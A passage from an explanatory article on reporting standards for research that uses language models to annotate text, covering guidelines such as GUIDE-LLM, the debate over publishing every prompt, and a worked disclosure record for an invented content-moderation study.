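The broadest rules come from Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 software engineering researchers. Their *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* contains eight guidelines and explicitly covers models that annotate text. They ask researchers to report versions, settings and prompt design, which the other standards also cover. They also ask for session traces (logs of the model's inputs and outputs) and results from an open model for comparison. For each recommendation, they specify whether the information must be in the paper or can go in supplementary material, which addresses most complaints about page limits.

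Other fields have their own reporting standards, including TRIPOD-LLM for health research. In public administration, *Tampering with Large Language Models* (Overton, Robison and Sheneman, 2025) treats reporting as the last of five decisions, after the choice of task, model, prompt and evaluation.

Most journal and publisher rules are more general. The American Political Science Association has an initiative on data access and research transparency, and the Association for Computing Machinery's 2026 policy requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself. A researcher who follows a general rule on data and code may still not know whether a prompt counts as either. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider the standards at top journals a minimum that has not closed the reporting gap.

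They also recommend archiving a dated copy of the files with a permanent identifier such as a DOI, because files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can change or disappear after publication. Angermeir and colleagues found one repository that had already expired.

Some researchers used GUIDE-LLM before the journal published it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (March 2026) includes a completed copy. The study used language models to converse with participants, coach them with feedback, and score the conversations. The GUIDE-LLM instructions, reprinted in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), are to make separate entries when models serve different purposes, because each use has its own prompts and risks. The GUIDE-LLM website links to more completed examples.

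Nobody has yet shown that any of these standards makes studies easier to reproduce. Korn and colleagues acknowledge this about their own guideline. Feuerriegel and colleagues recognise that checklists can turn into box-ticking, and kept theirs short partly for that reason. The badges that Angermeir and colleagues examined suggest the worry is justified, because even a review of the actual files did not guarantee that they would work a year later.

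### A standard script for prompts

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to standardise both the prompt and its description. Their script has fixed parts in a fixed order. It opens with an optional role and a task description that names the type of texts, the period they cover, the number of categories and the concept. An instruction then specifies which features of the text the model should look for.

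The category definitions come next, with the signals for and against each category and an optional question to distinguish similar categories. In the content moderation template, decision rule 1 would become a signal against RELEVANT.

The script then specifies the output, which is a label and the model's confidence (high, medium or low). Any worked examples follow. The last part is a space for the labels the model gave to earlier texts, and there is an instruction near the top to stay consistent with them unless the new text is clearly different.

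A shared prompt layout helps a second researcher find the part they want to vary. It also removes some arbitrary choices, such as whether the examples come before or after the definitions. But it leaves the wording of the definitions to each researcher, and many disputed labels stem from that wording.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera include the space for earlier labels because they think accumulated decisions reduce the influence of any one phrase. But it also makes each label depend on the texts that came before, so an early mistake could spread to later labels. A researcher who uses this option has to publish the order of the texts, and ideally repeat the run in another order.

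### Whether researchers should report every prompt

Some researchers in human-computer interaction object to blanket rules for reporting prompts. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 authors of papers about software that uses a language model. Such software may contain dozens of prompts, many for minor features. The interviewees argued that whether to report a prompt depends on context, and they also defended the use of proprietary models.

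Felix Navarro and colleagues open their paper with a line from one author's reply to reviewers, "We will add all prompts to an Appendix." They report that authors sometimes omit critical prompts to save space and sometimes obscure their contribution with long appendices. Their interviewees also felt that reviewers distrust papers involving language models and hold them to inconsistent standards, so authors add material mainly to reassure reviewers.

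Baltes and colleagues say the resulting advice is to disclose prompts selectively, depending on how central each one is to a paper's claims. They prefer fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. But selective disclosure also has some support in software engineering. One reviewer in Korn and colleagues' survey wrote, "If the prompt is core to the experiment, it must be disclosed."

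Even under the selective rule, an annotation study would have to publish its template, because the prompt is part of the measuring instrument. If a paper claims that talk about content moderation grew, the instructions that determined which posts counted as such talk are central to that claim. The two camps disagree mainly about supporting prompts, such as those that translate foreign-language posts before labelling or summarise long documents.

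When authors publish only the prompts they consider central, readers can't check the ones left out. A translation prompt that softens insults, for example, could change every later label for tone, even though it may look like a technical detail. For annotation studies, the better rule is probably to publish every prompt whose output can affect a label, with the minor ones in a supplement. A prompt used only to tidy the article's wording can stay private.

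The interviews are weak evidence about what most researchers think. Felix Navarro and colleagues warn that authors with bad experiences of peer review may have been more eager to take part, and most participants were junior researchers. These limits do not refute the practical point that some systems produce too many prompts to print. Feuerriegel and colleagues make an exception for agentic systems, in which a model plans its own steps and may write new prompts as it goes. For these systems, they accept source code, configuration files or a structured description of how the system works.

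### A worked disclosure record

The example record below, for the invented content moderation study, combines items from the standards and adds a few that matter for annotation, such as the order of the posts.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Label 1,000 posts, 500 from before the platform's rule change and 500 from after it, and compare the share of RELEVANT posts |
| Template | Version 4, the full template with both decision rules, frozen on 14 September 2026; text in `template.txt` |
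| Model | gemma-4-31B-it, open weights, downloaded on 7 September 2026; exact revision in `model.txt` |
| Run | 16 September 2026; one post per request, both periods mixed in random order; order in `order.csv`; three runs with identical labels |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 10 output tokens, no system prompt, no memory between requests; hardware and software versions in `environment.txt` |
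| Parser | Removes spaces and line breaks at either end, then accepts only RELEVANT or NOT_RELEVANT; treats anything else as missing |
| Raw outputs | `outputs.csv`, with the complete answer for every post and run; no invalid answers |
| Validation | 200 random posts, 100 from each period, none of them used to write the prompt; accuracy 94%, F1 0.86; human labels, codebook and notes on hard cases included |
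| Discarded prompts | Version 1: definitions only, tried on 60 posts. Version 2: added decision rule 2, same 60 posts. Version 3: added the examples, run on all 1,000 posts, 22.0% RELEVANT before and 27.6% after; replaced because it marked posts that only carried warnings. Full texts in `old_prompts` |
| Result | 22.0% RELEVANT in both periods |
| Licence | Template, codebook and human labels: CC BY 4.0. Code: MIT. Posts: restricted archive, because the platform forbids republication |

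The record also includes at least one complete prompt exactly as the model received it. The prompt for post 731 ends like this, with the slot filled in:

```
OUTPUT FORMAT
Answer with one label and no other text.

POST
Third suspension this year for my brother, and all he did was share
a news link.
```

The model's complete answer was "RELEVANT", and the parser accepted it. A filled-in prompt can reveal faults that aren't visible in the template, such as a program cutting off long posts or inserting the wrong column of the dataset.

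The licence determines what others may do with the files, but it is easy to forget. Angermeir and colleagues avoided redistributing the original researchers' materials, partly because some might have had no licence. Their software instead downloads the files from the source each time and applies the team's changes, which works only while the source stays online.

Most entries take a minute to write if the researcher keeps notes during the project. The discarded prompts are the most awkward to disclose. Version 3 gave a statistically significant rise, and the researcher replaced it after seeing that result, so a sceptical reader might suspect that the researcher preferred to find no change. The reader can use the archive to find the 28 posts that version 3 marked RELEVANT and version 4 did not, request access to them, and check whether they merely carry a warning.
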